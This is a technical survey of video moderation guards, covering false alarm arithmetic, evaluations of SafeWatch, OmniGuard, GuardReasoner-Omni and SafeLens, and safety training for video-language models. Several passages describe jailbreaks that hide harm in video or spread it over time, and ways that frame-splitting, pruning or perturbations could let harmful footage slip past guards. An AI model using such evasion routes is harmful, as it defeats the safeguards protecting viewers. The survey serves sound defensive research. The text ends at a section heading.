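A guard with a false alarm rate of 1% per frame that checks 32 frames per video flags 27.5% of harmless videos, or 2,750 a day for an operator that receives 10,000 harmless uploads a day. Cutting the rate to 0.1% per frame would reduce the share flagged to about 3%, but the guard would still flag about 59% of harmless hour-long videos if it checked 900 frames in each.

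An operator can instead require at least k flagged frames. For independent mistakes, the false alarm rate is then

P(false alarm) = 1 − Σⱼ C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to k − 1

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j frames out of N. Another option is to require a run of consecutive flags, on the reasoning that real harm usually lasts longer than one frame. The table compares these rules. For the last two columns, the guard flags 80% of harmful frames, again independently, and only flags on those frames count.

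| Rule | False alarms, 32 frames at 1% each | False alarms, 900 frames at 0.1% each | Detects harm in 1 frame | Detects harm in 4 neighbouring frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any frame | 27.5% | 59.4% | 80% | 99.8% |
| At least two frames | 4.1% | 22.7% | 0% | 97.3% |
| At least three frames | 0.4% | 6.3% | 0% | 81.9% |
| Two frames in a row | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0% | 89.6% |

Every rule except the first needs several frames from the harmful segment, so the operator has to sample more densely. If sampling is dense enough, requiring two flagged frames in a row looks like the best choice here, since it catches more than the three-frame rule and raises fewer false alarms.

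Averaging the frame scores over a whole video suits harm that fills most of it, but will usually miss a few bad seconds. Suppose harmless frames score 0.1 and harmful ones 0.9. One harmful frame among 32 raises the average from 0.1 to 0.125, and four raise it to 0.2, but four among 900 raise it only to 0.104. Taking the highest average over any four neighbouring frames avoids this dilution, because four harmful frames in a row average 0.9 in a video of any length.

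### When mistakes come in groups

A guard that misclassifies one frame of a beach scene as nudity will probably misclassify the next one too. Suppose the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames, and 32 frames come from eight scenes of four frames each. If all four frames of a scene always get the same label, there are only eight independent chances of a false positive, and the any-frame rule flags 7.7% of harmless videos. If the errors were independent across all 32 frames, it would flag 27.5%.

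However, every false alarm now consists of four flags in a row. Requiring two flags, three flags or two in a row therefore gives the same 7.7% false alarm rate, and the stricter rules have no advantage. The formula for independent frames overstates the false alarm rate of the any-frame rule and greatly understates the rates of the stricter rules. The error is largest for the two-in-a-row rule, because it depends on false flags being isolated.

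Mistakes also cluster in certain kinds of video. For example, a guard might wrongly flag 0.1% of frames in nine out of ten harmless videos and 9.1% in the tenth, which might show swimming, surgery or boxing. Its average is still 1% per frame. With 32 frames and the any-frame rule, it flags about 12% of all harmless videos, including 95% of the difficult ones. Requiring three flags reduces the total to about 6%, but the guard still flags 57% of the difficult videos. The overall false alarm rate therefore greatly understates how often a swimming channel's videos would be flagged.

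### Setting the threshold on whole videos

Because of this clustering, an operator can't reliably calculate the false alarm rate per video from the rate per frame. It is safer to measure it directly on harmless videos that resemble real uploads. The operator runs each video through the full procedure and gives it a single score, which is the highest frame score under the any-frame rule, or the third-highest if the rule requires three flags. To allow false alarms on 1% of harmless videos, the operator then sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of these videos exceed.

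Setting a guard's threshold and measuring its false alarm rate both take many harmless clips. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* describes a threshold of 0.45, set to give 5% false alarms on 30 harmless clips. Five per cent of 30 is one or two clips, so the threshold depends almost entirely on the few clips with the highest scores. When the sample of 30 was redrawn, the threshold ranged from 0.28 to 0.88. For a guard with a true false alarm rate of 5%, the measured rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points on 30 clips and 0.7 on 1,000. Even a guard that flags none of 30 harmless clips could have a true rate of nearly 10%.

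The threshold also depends on how many frames the system inspects, since the highest of 900 scores tends to exceed the highest of 32. If mistakes were independent, keeping false alarms to 1% of videos would allow about one wrong flag per 3,200 frames for a 32-frame sample, and about one per 90,000 for a 900-frame sample. An operator who handles both short clips and films therefore needs separate thresholds for different lengths. Operators should also check the supposedly harmless videos before using them to set the threshold, because a few harmful ones can push it far too high.

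### How image guards have scored on video

In *SafeWatch*, Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) tested image guards on video while evaluating their own video guard. They gave the image guards uniformly sampled frames and applied the any-frame rule to each category, so a video received every flag that any of its sampled frames received. The test videos covered sexual content, harassment, violence, misinformation, illegal activity and extremism. The image guards included LlavaGuard-34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters, and Llama Guard 3 Vision, a smaller one from Meta. The team also tested Microsoft's Azure moderation service for video, which covered only four of the six categories.

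| Guard | Average category accuracy | Sexual content | Violence | Seconds per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-34B | 20.1% | 34.0% | 19.1% | 23.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 24.6% | 66.8% | 12.0% | 4.5 |
| Azure moderation service | 35.0% (four categories) | 66.8% | 17.4% | 6.9 |

On the four categories that Azure covered, LlavaGuard averaged 23.4% and Llama Guard 3 Vision 28.1%, so Azure's lead is smaller than the overall averages suggest. At these speeds, moderating 10,000 videos a day would take nearly three copies of LlavaGuard running continuously, but only about half the capacity of one copy of Llama Guard 3 Vision. Llama Guard 3 Vision is faster partly because it returns a verdict without an explanation.

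Even these low accuracies overstate how well the guards detect harmful video, because each category also contains harmless clips, which a guard gets right by not flagging them. When the team reordered and reworded the policies, Llama Guard 3 Vision scored exactly one sixth (16.7%) or one fifth (20.0%) in every category, which suggests it gave every clip the same answer. If so, a guard that never flagged anything would average about 18%, only a little below the two image guards' results in the main test.

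LlavaGuard may be somewhat better than this implies. Its F1 score was 67.8%, against 28.0% for Llama Guard 3 Vision. It may often have flagged harmful videos but assigned them the wrong category, which would matter less to an operator who has a person review every flagged video.

Chen and colleagues also report recall on other collections. The results vary enormously with the kind of harm.

| Test videos | LlavaGuard-34B | Llama Guard 3 Vision |
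|---|---|---|
| Sexual content (LSPD) | 37.3% | 91.6% |
| Violence (XD-Violence) | 25.3% | 54.5% |
| Crime and other abnormal events (UCF-Crime) | 13.7% | 2.1% |
| Firearms | 68.2% | 4.5% |
| Road accidents | 19.6% | 0% |
| Misinformation (FakeSV) | 5.4% | 7.1% |

At a given threshold, the any-frame rule flags every video that the stricter rules would flag, so none of those rules could have raised these numbers. The misses must come from the guards, their policies or the choice of frames. Inspecting frames separately doesn't fully explain them, since InternVL2-8B, a general model that can take the frames together, had a recall of only 3.2% on UCF-Crime, compared with 88.5% for GPT-4o, another such model.

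Llama Guard 3 Vision's recall of 54.5% for violence overstates its usefulness, because it appears to have flagged harmless videos at a higher rate than violent ones. The published percentages fit a test set of 99 violent videos and 29 harmless ones, of which it would have flagged 54 (55%) and 21 (72%). LlavaGuard flagged 25% of the violent videos and 21% of the harmless ones. Neither guard would be much use for finding violence in similar footage. For sexual content, the same calculation gives 83 harmful videos and 14 harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 76 of the harmful videos and 3 of the harmless ones, which makes it a useful detector, although 14 harmless videos are too few to establish its false alarm rate.

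A more recent comparison, *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026), also found large differences between categories when it tested QwenGuard-7B, a newer guard from the LlavaGuard project, on AI-generated videos from the SafeWatch collection. It put harmless clips in a separate category, so a guard gets no credit for them under violence or harassment. QwenGuard averaged 37.7% over the seven categories, with 32.3% for violence, 4.3% for harassment, and 0% for both misinformation and extremism. The average implies about 96% for sexual content. QwenGuard also put about 18% of the harmless videos in a harmful category.

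Qwen3-VL-2B, a small general model with no extra training for this task, averaged 38.4% in the same test, and GPT-5.4 reached 59.1%. A newer or larger general model may therefore be a better frame guard than a specialised one, but it needs testing in that role. The absolute numbers are uncertain, since Nahin and colleagues found several wrong labels when they checked a random sample of the SafeWatch data. The Azure score is from 2024 and is weak evidence of how the service performs today, so operators should test a moderation service on their own footage before buying it.

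### Asking the model about one frame first

A video-language model can also act as its own image guard. In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that models are better at refusing harmful material in still images than in video. Across four open models, harmful requests succeeded 66% of the time on average when the material was shown as video, but 47% when the same frames were shown as separate images.

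Their defence uses this difference. Before the model processes a video, the system picks one frame at random and gives it, as an image, to the same model with an instruction to look for anything harmful, illegal or dangerous. If the model replies "I'm sorry", the system blocks the video. The team compared this filter with AdaShield, which adds a written instruction telling the model to check for unsafe content before answering. The table gives the attack success rates.

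| Model | No defence | AdaShield | One-frame filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.3% | 73.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.2% | 15.7% | 0.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65.3% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 50.7% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Average | 67.3% | 29.5% | 17.4% |

The filter reduced the average by about 50 percentage points. Most of its lead over AdaShield comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the written instruction hardly helped. On InternVL3.5-8B, AdaShield did better.

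The extra computation is small. Each eight-second test video supplied 32 frames, so one more image adds roughly 3% to the visual tokens if it uses as many tokens as a video frame. The user also has to wait for the model to judge the image before it starts on the video. False alarms could be a more serious problem, but Kang and colleagues did not report them. Their comparison covers only harmful videos, so a filter that blocked every video would have scored a perfect 0%.

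One frame was enough in this test because the harmful material was visible throughout each video. If it appeared for only 4 seconds of a two-minute video, a random frame would show it about 3% of the time. An operator can apply the same check to a full grid of frames, but false alarms then accumulate, as with any other guard. Using one model for both jobs saves memory, but a perturbation that misleads its vision encoder could defeat both the filter and the model.

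### Harm that no single frame shows

Play a video of someone slipping a wallet into a stranger's coat pocket backwards, and it shows a theft. The frames are identical, so a guard that scores each one separately gives both versions the same scores. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* turns this into a short proof. Under the any-frame rule, a scan of every frame flags a video when

max s(fₜ) > τ

where s(fₜ) is the score of frame t and τ is the threshold. Rearranging the frames doesn't change the maximum. If the guard passes a harmless arrangement, it must therefore also pass a harmful arrangement of the same frames, whatever the threshold. The argument also covers counts and averages. A run of flags does depend on order, but if the guard flags no frame at all, there is no run to find.

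Harm can also come from a combination of scenes. One shot might show a woman's face and another, a minute later, the front door and street sign of her home. Either could appear in an ordinary travel video, but together they tell viewers where she lives. Frame guards also miss spoken threats because frames contain no sound.

One test used AI-generated clips from a benchmark of harm that unfolds over time. An image guard called Q16 checked eight of the 97 frames in each clip and passed 107 clips that a model reading the frames in order judged harmful. Scanning all 97 frames caught 35 of these, but Q16 flagged no frame in the other 72. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL, inspected 29 clips of this kind one frame at a time and flagged only seven. Neither denser sampling nor a stronger model caught most of the missed clips. The benchmark targets this weakness, so image guards probably miss a much smaller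 share of ordinary harmful uploads.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Scene Jail* that frame filtering nearly eliminated several attacks on video-language models, but attacks that spread their meaning over time still succeeded in about 72% of attempts.

Frame guards can still prevent much of the harm when the material is openly harmful. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied AI-generated video that reaches viewers in short pieces as it is generated. Without a defence, viewers saw an average of 46 harmful frames out of 81. A system that called a video-language model to judge suspicious pieces reduced this to 2.35. When a frame detector judged the pieces instead, viewers saw almost six more harmful frames, but the system still blocked most of them.

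Viewers don't always need smooth motion to recognise harm that builds up over time. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, 110 people judged harmful clips that had passed the eight-frame check, each seeing the clips in only one form. They said they would block 71% of the clips when they watched the video, 60% when they saw eight stills from each clip together, 16% when the frames were shuffled, and 10% when they saw a single frame. The frames a guard already samples may therefore provide much of the missing information if the guard receives them together and in order.

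## Guard models that judge the whole video

A video guard model reads the sampled frames together and in order, so it can catch harm that no single frame shows. The operator also doesn't need a rule for combining verdicts on separate frames. But the guard may process surprisingly few frames, and it can have a high false alarm rate even if its published scores are good.

### Uploads, requests and answers

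Similar guard models can judge different things. A platform that receives a clip of a car theft must decide whether the clip itself breaks its rules, and it may well allow the clip as news. An assistant that receives the same clip with a request for instructions must judge the two together. A guard can also judge the assistant's answer, which is harmless if the assistant refused the harmful request.

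| What the guard judges | What it needs | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| An uploaded video | The video and the policy | Once per upload |
| A request | The video and the user's text | Every time a user asks something |
| An answer | The video, the text and the answer | Before the user sees the answer |

A capable model can score badly if it is asked the wrong question. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-Omni, a general model that accepts video and sound, whether "the human user's request" was harmful. On UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance footage, the model had an F1 score of 0, meaning it correctly flagged none of the videos. On a collection that pairs videos with text requests, it scored 69.9%. The difference may arise because a recording of a robbery with no question attached isn't obviously a harmful request.

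### How SafeWatch processes a video

SafeWatch, which Chen and colleagues introduced in December 2024, judges uploaded videos. Its starting point is InternVL2-8B, a general video-language model. It works as follows:

1. A small network splits the video into events, which are stretches where roughly the same thing is happening.
2. The system takes one frame from each event.
3. A vision encoder converts each frame into visual tokens.
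4. The language model encodes each policy separately.
5. The system scores how relevant each visual token is to each policy, keeps the K highest-scoring tokens for each policy and discards the rest.
6. The model writes a description of the video, a yes-or-no flag for each policy, and an explanation.

Existing software can find cuts between shots, but one event may span several shots. To train the network to separate events rather than shots, the team ran a shot detector on 742 videos and had people correct the results, mainly by merging shots. On 74 of these videos, held out for testing, the network reached an F1 score of 94.6%, compared with 87.8% for the shot detector.

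The videos in SafeWatch's test set last 61 seconds and contain 7.4 events on average, so the guard typically receives one frame for every 8 seconds of video. At 256 tokens per frame, a video takes about 1,900 tokens, whereas one frame a second would take about 15,600. The guard can follow the order of events but gets almost no information about motion within each one. People who saw eight stills in order recognised most of the harm they recognised in the full video, so one frame per event may often be enough.

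Step 4 addresses a bias in ordinary language models, which may weight a policy differently depending on its place in a long list. SafeWatch encodes each policy separately and gives all of them the same position relative to the video. In InternVL2-8B, the correlation between a policy's position and the attention it received was −0.90, so earlier policies tended strongly to receive more. In SafeWatch, it was −0.09. The correlation between attention and the category that the video actually violated rose from 0.01 to 0.73.

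Policy wording still matters. When the team shuffled and reworded the policies, SafeWatch's average accuracy fell from about 72% to 64.7%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. If the order no longer has much effect, the rewording must have caused most of the drop. Accuracy also fell, to 64.5%, when each policy exempted one subcategory. Operators should therefore retest the guard after editing a rule, even if the change looks minor.

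### A small example of token pruning

The relevance of visual token j to policy i is

rᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ (qₘ · kⱼ)

where qᵢ is a vector that the model computes for the policy, kⱼ is a vector for the visual token, and the sum runs over all policies. The product qᵢ · kⱼ is large when the token matches the policy well. Averaging rᵢⱼ over all the tokens gives the relevance of the whole video to policy i.

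Suppose a video has only four tokens and the guard has three policies. Each cell below gives an invented match, then the resulting relevance.

| Visual token | Violence | Sexual content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fist | 6 → 0.60 | 2 → 0.20 | 2 → 0.20 |
| Face | 3 → 0.30 | 3 → 0.30 | 4 → 0.40 |
| Wall | 1 → 0.25 | 1 → 0.25 | 2 → 0.50 |
| Caption | 1 → 0.10 | 1 → 0.10 | 8 → 0.80 |
| Average relevance | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

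With K = 1, the violence policy keeps the fist, the sexual content policy keeps the face, and the misinformation policy keeps the caption, so the system discards the wall. With K = 2, the misinformation policy keeps the caption and the wall, even though the face matches that policy better. This happens because the formula divides each token's matches among the policies, so a token that matches no policy well can still have a high score for one of them. Adding a policy also changes the denominator, which can change which tokens the existing policies keep.

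Chen and colleagues report that pruning up to 90% of the tokens lowers accuracy by less than 1%. Beyond that, accuracy falls quickly, from 72.6% at the standard setting to 65.3% with 95% pruned and 55.9% with 99% pruned. The drop is larger for categories absent from training, where average accuracy falls from 82.7% to 69.7% at 95% pruning. Moderate pruning seems to help, since a version without it reached only 69.9% on the main benchmark.

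Pruning saves little time. The version without it took 4.2 seconds per video, the standard version 3.9 seconds, and the version with 99% pruned 3.7 seconds. The model has to process all the visual tokens once before it can score them, and this first pass takes about 97 trillion operations at every pruning rate. Pruning only reduces the computation needed to write the answer, from 31.5 to 28.3 billion operations per output token.

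### Training and labels

SafeWatch's training has three stages. In the first, the model is trained on moderation with 80,000 videos, along with captioning and question answering, and on 30,000 ordinary videos to preserve its general abilities. The second stage turns on pruning and uses all 199,604 moderation videos. Without this stage, the model sometimes repeated itself. The third stage uses 60,000 pairs of better and worse explanations to make the output shorter and more specific and to reduce false alarms.

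Average accuracy rose from 29.1% for the base model to 63.9%, 67.3% and 72.6% after the first, second and third stages. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without separate policy encoding or pruning, reached 62.0%. This accounts for about three quarters of the total improvement, so most of the gain came from the data. Of SafeWatch's special features, separate policy encoding contributed most, and removing it lowered accuracy by 7.4 points.

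The dataset contains 2 million videos in six categories of harm. Six AI models helped label it, one event at a time. One model proposed a label and an explanation, the others supported or opposed them, and a stronger model such as GPT-4o decided whether they agreed. If they didn't, the stronger model revised the proposal for another round.

People then checked samples from batches of 64 videos. They rejected 448 of 3,247 batches on first inspection, and the team discarded 106 that failed again after relabelling. The remaining 3,141 batches contain 201,024 videos, the same number as the training and test sets combined. So about a tenth of the 2 million videos went through this process, and people looked at only some of those.

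### Results on SafeWatch's own benchmark

The test set has 830 real videos and 590 AI-generated ones. The table gives results for the real videos, except in the last column, which comes from a separate test in which the models returned labels without explanations. All the comparison models date from 2024.

| Model | Average accuracy | F1 | Seconds per video | Accuracy, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
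| InternVL2-8B | 29.1% | 41.1% | 4.3 | 36.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.5% | 62.5% | 8.5 | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 76.5% | 6.3 | 82.2% |
| SafeWatch | 72.6% | 86.7% | 3.9 | 91.4% |

On the AI-generated videos, SafeWatch averaged 72.0% and GPT-4o 44.8%. People rated SafeWatch's explanations 8.2 out of 10 and GPT-4o's 7.6. At 3.9 seconds per video, one copy of SafeWatch could handle about 22,000 videos a day.

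The comparison favours SafeWatch because the labels for its training and test videos came from the same process. SafeWatch was trained on nearly 200,000 examples of how the annotators interpreted the rules, while GPT-4o had only the written policy. One of the annotators was InternVL2-8B, SafeWatch's base model. The gap is widest where the rules leave the most room for interpretation. SafeWatch scored 67.4% on misinformation and GPT-4o scored 14.4%, but on sexual content they scored 89.6% and 81.6%.

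SafeWatch's lead over GPT-4o also shrinks from 29 points to 9 when the models return only labels, and GPT-4o does better on violence and illegal activity. This doesn't prove that explanations make a guard less accurate, because F1 fell for both models in the same test, from 86.7% to 77.8% for SafeWatch. The two tests may have counted correct answers differently. Either way, the 29-point lead applies to only one output format and isn't a general measure of how much better SafeWatch recognises harm.

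### Results on other collections

Videos from other sources should be a stronger test. Chen and colleagues tested SafeWatch on five existing collections and on three categories absent from its training. However, four of the five collections are also sources for SafeWatch's dataset, and the team tested on random subsets, so some test videos may have been in the training data.

The published precision and recall fit the counts in the next table, to within a tenth of a percentage point.

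| Test videos | Listed as a source of SafeWatch's data | Harmful videos flagged | Harmless videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content (LSPD) | Yes | 82 of 83 | 5 of 14 |
| Violence (XD-Violence) | Yes | 92 of 99 | 1 of 29 |
| Crime (UCF-Crime) | Not by name | 92 of 95 | 1 of 15 |
| Misinformation (FakeSV) | Yes | 38 of 56 | 9 of 40 |
| Misinformation (FVC) | Yes | 72 of 77 | 15 of 22 |
| Child safety | No | 75 of 92 | 13 of 73 |
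| Firearms | No | 22 of 22 | 1 of 9 |
| Road accidents | No | 53 of 56 | 0 of 11 |

If these counts are right, SafeWatch flagged 91% of the harmful videos and 21% of the harmless ones. The harmless videos may be harder to classify than everyday uploads, so an operator's false alarm rate may differ. Most of the groups are also too small to establish a false alarm rate.

The FVC result shows how accuracy can mislead. SafeWatch's published accuracy is 79.8%, well above GPT-4o's 44.4%. But a guard that flagged every video would score 77.8%, and SafeWatch nearly does this, flagging 15 of the 22 genuine videos. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a guard can't verify facts by watching a video. It can only look for signs of manipulation or a misleading context.

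Child safety is the most informative of the new categories because it has the most harmless videos. In that category, GPT-4o flagged 62 of the 92 harmful videos and 8 of the 73 harmless ones. SafeWatch flagged more of both, so the two models may differ mainly in how readily they flag videos.

SafeWatch's reported accuracies of 87.8% for firearms and 78.5% for road accidents conflict with its precision and recall. It flagged every firearm video with a precision of 95.7%, so its accuracy on firearms must be at least 95.7%. The accuracy figures may also have required the right category, but the tests, with 31 firearm videos and 67 road accident videos, were too small to support firm conclusions.

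### What an error in splitting or pruning would hide

Chen and colleagues measure accuracy, speed, explanations and adaptation to new policies. None of their experiments includes an adversary who targets the event splitter or the pruning step, so the results don't show how well either would withstand an attack.

Even ordinary splitting errors can hide a scene. Suppose the splitter finds 94.6% of the boundaries between events, as it would if its precision and recall were equal, and misses the rest independently. A video with 7.4 events has 6.4 boundaries, so about 30% of such videos would be missing at least one. If the missing boundary merges a 4-second assault with 8 seconds of ordinary street footage, a random frame from the merged event has a one-in-three chance of showing the assault. If it doesn't show the assault, SafeWatch may describe a quiet street, and a reviewer who reads the explanation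 will find nothing wrong.

A pruning error hides something smaller, such as a knife in the corner of a frame that the model otherwise processes. The guard itself produces the relevance scores, so an altered picture that misleads the guard could also make it discard the evidence. This risk applies to any guard that selects which parts of its input to keep.

An operator can limit the damage by setting a maximum length for events. If no event can exceed four seconds, a one-minute video supplies at least 15 frames instead of seven or eight and uses about twice as many tokens. The splitter also needs testing on scenes that fade into each other and on long recordings from fixed cameras, because it was developed from software for finding cuts. The operator can look for errors in live use by rerunning a random sample of passed videos with evenly spaced frames and no pruning. Any changed verdict marks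 a case where splitting or pruning may have hidden something.

### Guards that write out their reasoning

OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni accept text, images, video and sound, and each comes in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Both start from Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model from Alibaba, and learn to explain their verdicts by imitating explanations from larger models.

*OmniGuard* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained guard models on more than 210,000 samples, each pairing an input with a safety label, any categories it violates and a written critique. On SafeWatch's benchmark, this time scored only on safe-or-unsafe verdicts, the 7-billion-parameter version reached an F1 score of 90.9% and the 3-billion-parameter version 92.3%, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4o. The smaller version was less accurate overall, at 82.0% against 85.7%, so its higher F1 score doesn't make it the better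 guard.

GuardReasoner-Omni trained on 181,000 samples in two steps. It first learned to write its reasoning before its verdict. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and learns from a score for each, then concentrated on difficult examples. The team had the model answer each example eight times and kept only those it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. An answer in the correct format earns

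R = A − C

where A is 0.5 for a correct verdict on the user's request plus 0.5 for a correct verdict on the assistant's answer. C is a penalty for length. It applies only if both verdicts are correct and the answer has more than 250 tokens:

C = 0.4 × tanh((L − 250)/250)

where L is the number of tokens. A fully correct answer of 500 tokens earns about 0.70. The penalty can never exceed 0.4, so a correct answer always earns at least 0.6, however long it is, while an answer with one wrong verdict earns 0.5. The model therefore has a reason to be brief but never gains by giving up a correct verdict to save words. With the penalty, the average length for the 3-billion version fell from 281 tokens to 177, and its F1 score across all media stayed at 86.2%.

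GuardReasoner-Omni was trained on one frame per second, up to 128 frames per video, each at most about 224 × 224 pixels. If the same limit applied in use, frames would be more than a second apart in videos longer than about two minutes. In a ten-minute video, they would be 4.7 seconds apart, and a 2-second scene would fall between them 57% of the time. Splitting the video into two-minute pieces avoids this but causes more false alarms.

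Zhu and colleagues compare GuardReasoner-Omni's accuracy with the figures published for SafeWatch.

| Test videos | GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | SafeWatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | 89.7% | 89.7% | 96.4% |
| XD-Violence | 94.0% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| FVC | 62.4% | 57.4% | 79.8% |

The guards in these rows were tested on different sets of videos. SafeWatch's result for UCF-Crime comes from about 110 videos, of which 86% were harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score 86%. GuardReasoner-Omni's result comes from 290 videos. Its accuracy and F1 score imply that between 46% and 56% were harmful, so its 89.7% is more impressive than it looks beside SafeWatch's 96.4%. Both guards also trained on data from some of these collections.

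On FVC, the larger GuardReasoner-Omni misjudged 119 of 279 videos. Its F1 score was 91.4% on one collection that pairs videos with text requests, but only 57.9% on another. It can also judge an assistant's answers, but its developers' eight tests of that ability use text, images and sound, not video, so they don't show whether it can judge an answer about a video.

### What written reasoning adds

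For OmniGuard, Zhu and colleagues trained one version of the 7-billion-parameter model on labels alone and another on labels with critiques. The critiques raised the average F1 score for video from 79.8% to 81.4%. They seem to matter more when the harm lies in the combination of a video and a question. On Video-SafetyBench, which tests such combinations, training on labels alone lowered the model's accuracy, while training with critiques raised it.

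A gain of 1.6 points for video alone may not justify the delay. If a server produces 50 tokens a second for each request, 177 tokens of reasoning take about 3.5 seconds, while a short label takes a fraction of a second. For SafeWatch, writing about 200 tokens accounts for only around 5% of all operations, but it takes a larger share of the time because the model produces tokens one after another.

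A guard may be able to keep some of the benefit without the wait. OmniGuard's comparison concerns the model's training data and doesn't show that a guard has to write explanations in use. A guard could learn from explanations, return a short label for each video, and write an explanation only for the videos it flags. YuFeng-XGuard, a guard for text, already gives its first verdict as a single token and explains it on request. A video guard would need testing in this mode, because GuardReasoner-Omni writes its reasoning first and may depend on it to reach the right verdict.

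### Later guards and comparisons between them

SafeLens, the 2026 guard by Nahin and colleagues, reasons at length only about difficult videos. A small classifier first takes the guard model's internal features as input, while another model writes a caption for each frame. If the classifier's confidence is too low, a slower stage reasons about the captions and the classifier's scores. If the fast stage took one second, the slow stage took five, and a fifth of videos needed both, the average time per video would be two seconds. But a video that the fast stage wrongly passes with high confidence never reaches the slow stage, so an operator should also check samples of the videos passed with high confidence.

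SafeLens used far less training data than SafeWatch. Only about 130,000 videos, or 6.5% of SafeWatch's dataset, are public, and Nahin and colleagues kept 48,000 samples. They estimated whether training on each example would help or hurt the model's performance on a validation set, and removed examples that didn't help with their own category or that hurt performance overall.

Nahin and colleagues report that SafeLens outperforms SafeWatch, OmniGuard, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at lower cost. However, they used the real videos from SafeWatch's test set for validation, so SafeLens's score on those videos is not an independent result. The AI-generated videos are a fairer test because they were not used for validation.

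Specialised guards may also need other information. *BLM-Guard* (2026) covers short video advertisements, where the problem may be a spoken claim that no frame shows. It beat all the comparison models on its developers' own benchmark, where those models received evenly spaced frames and a transcript of the speech. Operators would probably find it easier to add a transcript to an existing guard's input than to train a new guard.

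Fully independent comparisons are scarce, because the teams that publish them usually have a guard of their own in the test. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) is useful because it tests SafeWatch alongside the smaller GuardReasoner-Omni and a guard called PerceptGuard. But when an input combines text and video, the text and image guards get only the text, while SafeWatch gets the video and any accompanying text. An image guard's low score on those tasks therefore doesn't measure how well it would judge the frames.

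An operator choosing between guards can test them on the same set of videos, giving each the task it will perform in use. Guards that accept the same kinds of input should also receive the same frames, text and policy. The set needs at least several hundred harmless videos from the operator's own service, since the published tests of SafeWatch on outside collections contain only about 210 harmless videos in total.

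## Safety training for video-language models

Safety training uses examples of good and bad answers to change the model that answers the user, whereas a guard model works alongside that model.

### Harmless words with a harmful video

Many models refuse an openly harmful request but answer the same request when the harmful part is in the video. Liu and colleagues' Video-SafetyBench measures this gap with 1,132 generated ten-second videos covering 48 kinds of harm. Each video has an openly harmful request and a harmless-sounding version that replaces the harmful words with a reference such as "the device shown in the video". The user's goal is the same in both.

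On average, the models gave harmful answers to 39.1% of the openly harmful requests and 67.2% of the harmless-sounding ones. The rate rose from 14.8% to 43.3% for GPT-4o and from 35.2% to 68.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For LLaVA-Video-7B it rose only from 77.7% to 84.5%, because that model seldom refused either kind. The gap is likely because the models learned to refuse mainly from text, so they react more strongly to harmful words than to harmful pictures. Larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL were no safer on the harmless-sounding requests, with the 7-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions giving harmful answers 68.7%, 73.2% and 74.0% of the time.

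Much of the problem exists without motion. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave harmful answers to 66.9% of the harmless-sounding requests with one frame and 77.2% with 64 frames. Training on still images might therefore correct much of the problem.

The benchmark scores each answer using the probability p(k) that its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, assigns to each rating k:

score = Σ k × p(k), for k from 1 to 5

An answer counts as harmful if its score, the average of the possible ratings weighted by the judge's probabilities, is above 2.85. If the judge assigns a probability of 40% to a rating of 1, 35% to 4 and 25% to 5, the score is 0.40 + 1.40 + 1.25 = 3.05, so the answer counts as harmful even though the most likely rating, 1, would make it safe. Using the full set of probabilities raised the judge's agreement with people from 88% to 91%.

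### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might answer a harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm in the video, or it might recognise the harm and answer anyway. Better vision would help only with the first problem. In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two problems using six open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 5,020 videos from three benchmarks, with eight frames per video.

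Harmless-sounding requests again drew harmful answers more often than openly harmful requests about the same videos, at 48.3% on average compared with 35.8%. The average refusal rate was 14.2% for the harmless-sounding requests and 53.1% for the openly harmful ones. One of the six models, MiniCPM-V-4.5, showed the opposite pattern, giving harmful answers to 55.2% of the harmless-sounding requests and 64.2% of the openly harmful ones.

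The team then asked the same models to report facts about each video, such as whether it showed a weapon and how many people were visible. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 96%. This is weak evidence that the models recognised the harm, because a model can count the people in a scene without detecting that one of them is committing a crime. In a more direct check on 300 videos, the models' accounts of the harmful intent at least partly matched a reference explanation in 90% of cases.

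If that rate held for all the videos, the models failed to recognise the harm in about 10% of them but gave harmful answers to 48%. At least 38 of those 48 percentage points, about four in five harmful answers, would then involve harm the model could recognise. The estimate is rough because partial matches counted, but it suggests that poor vision isn't the main cause.

The models' internal activity points the same way. Using separate text and image data, the team averaged the internal vectors for inputs that a model refused (μ_refusal) and for all others (μ_other). The direction from one average to the other is

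w = (μ_refusal − μ_other) / ‖μ_refusal − μ_other‖

The further an input's vector lies along w, the more the input resembles those that the model refuses. In all six models, harmful videos with harmless-sounding requests scored lower along w, on average, than openly harmful text without a video. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the lower scores cause the models' failures to refuse.

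### How far a strict prompt goes

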